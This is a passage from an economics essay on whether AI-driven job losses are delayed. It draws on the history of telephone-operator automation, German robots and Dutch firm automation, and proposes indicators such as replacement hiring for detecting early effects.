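When an American city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. The switch eliminated nearly 2% of young women's jobs in a city. Because turnover among operators was high, the switch may have eliminated a potential first job for 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected generations.

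Later generations of young women were nevertheless just as likely to be employed. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such staff before, and others found lower-paid work in restaurants.

Existing operators fared worse. The researchers used family trees that recorded married names to follow them from one census to the next, ten years later. Operators over 25 whose city had switched were about seven percentage points less likely to be working than those in cities that had not, and operators of all ages who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

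The number of operators at AT&T dropped suddenly because an exchange had to connect every call by hand until the last day before it switched to automation. Turnover was high enough to reduce staff earlier. As many as 40% of operators left each year, so an exchange that stopped replacing them could have lost 78% of its staff in three years, about as long as it took to prepare for the switch. Firms can easily shrink through attrition only when the work declines as gradually as the staff, which is more likely with AI that takes over one task at a time.

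| | Existing workers | New entrants | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in Germany | Mostly kept by their plants; those who had to leave lost earnings | Fewer careers in manufacturing, more in services | 20 years |
| Automation in Dutch firms | More likely to leave; lost 9% of a year's earnings | Not studied | Five years after automation |
| Telephone operators | More often out of work or in lower-paying jobs | Lost a common first job but found others | Immediate drop in jobs; existing operators followed for ten years |

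The fall in junior hiring at American firms that use AI most resembles the German case, in which employers kept their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. The Dutch and American cases show that employers do not always do this. Other employers do not always make up for the lost jobs either. Feigenbaum and Gross found a weaker recovery for young women in cities that depended on manufacturing or where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

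### Whether there is a delay at all

Employers may have cut few jobs because AI gives them little reason to cut more. Half of the companies that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed wrote that AI would not replace any roles, while 44% described some replacement. Executives who use AI for less than two hours a week may be right to expect little change.

Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ widely. The March version of the survey paper cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.66% in total over ten years, which few employers would notice. It also cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who drew on past technological revolutions to predict gains of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, or between 8% and 14% over a decade. Both forecasts predate today's AI agents.

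AI could also have large effects without reducing employment if firms sell enough extra output. The executives expect most of the gain in 2026 to come from higher revenue, which suggests this could happen.

Staff numbers alone cannot separate these possibilities in the first few years, but other records could.

| | Output per worker | Share of leavers whom firms replace | Staff compared with similar firms without AI |
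|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses are delayed | Rises once firms reorganise | Falls early | Falls later |
| AI has little effect | Barely changes | Does not change | Does not change |
| Demand grows enough | Rises early or late | Does not fall for long | Does not change, or rises |

Whether firms replace workers who leave is the most useful early sign of job losses, but few available datasets record it. Researchers would need to know why each person left, whether the firm filled the same post and how much the firm produced. Even then, a fall in replacement hiring could be temporary, for example if employers were waiting to find out what AI can do.

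Improvements in AI make it harder to test whether slow reorganisation delays job losses. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 start to cut jobs in 2027, they may have reorganised by then, or AI may have become good enough to do the work. Comparing them with firms that adopted it in 2025 would help. If reorganisation takes years, the earlier adopters should have cut more jobs by 2027. If better models are the cause, both groups should start cutting at about the same time. Early adopters tend to be growing firms, so researchers would also need something like GitHub's contract dates to explain why some firms adopted AI before others.

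Researchers would also have to wait for the effect to become large enough to detect. Suppose 10% of a firm's staff leave each year and AI leads it to replace nine out of ten of them instead of all ten. The firm is 1% smaller after one year and about 5% smaller after five. A study that can detect only differences of more than 2% would miss the decline for the first two years, roughly as long as the Danish researchers could observe workplaces after the release of ChatGPT.
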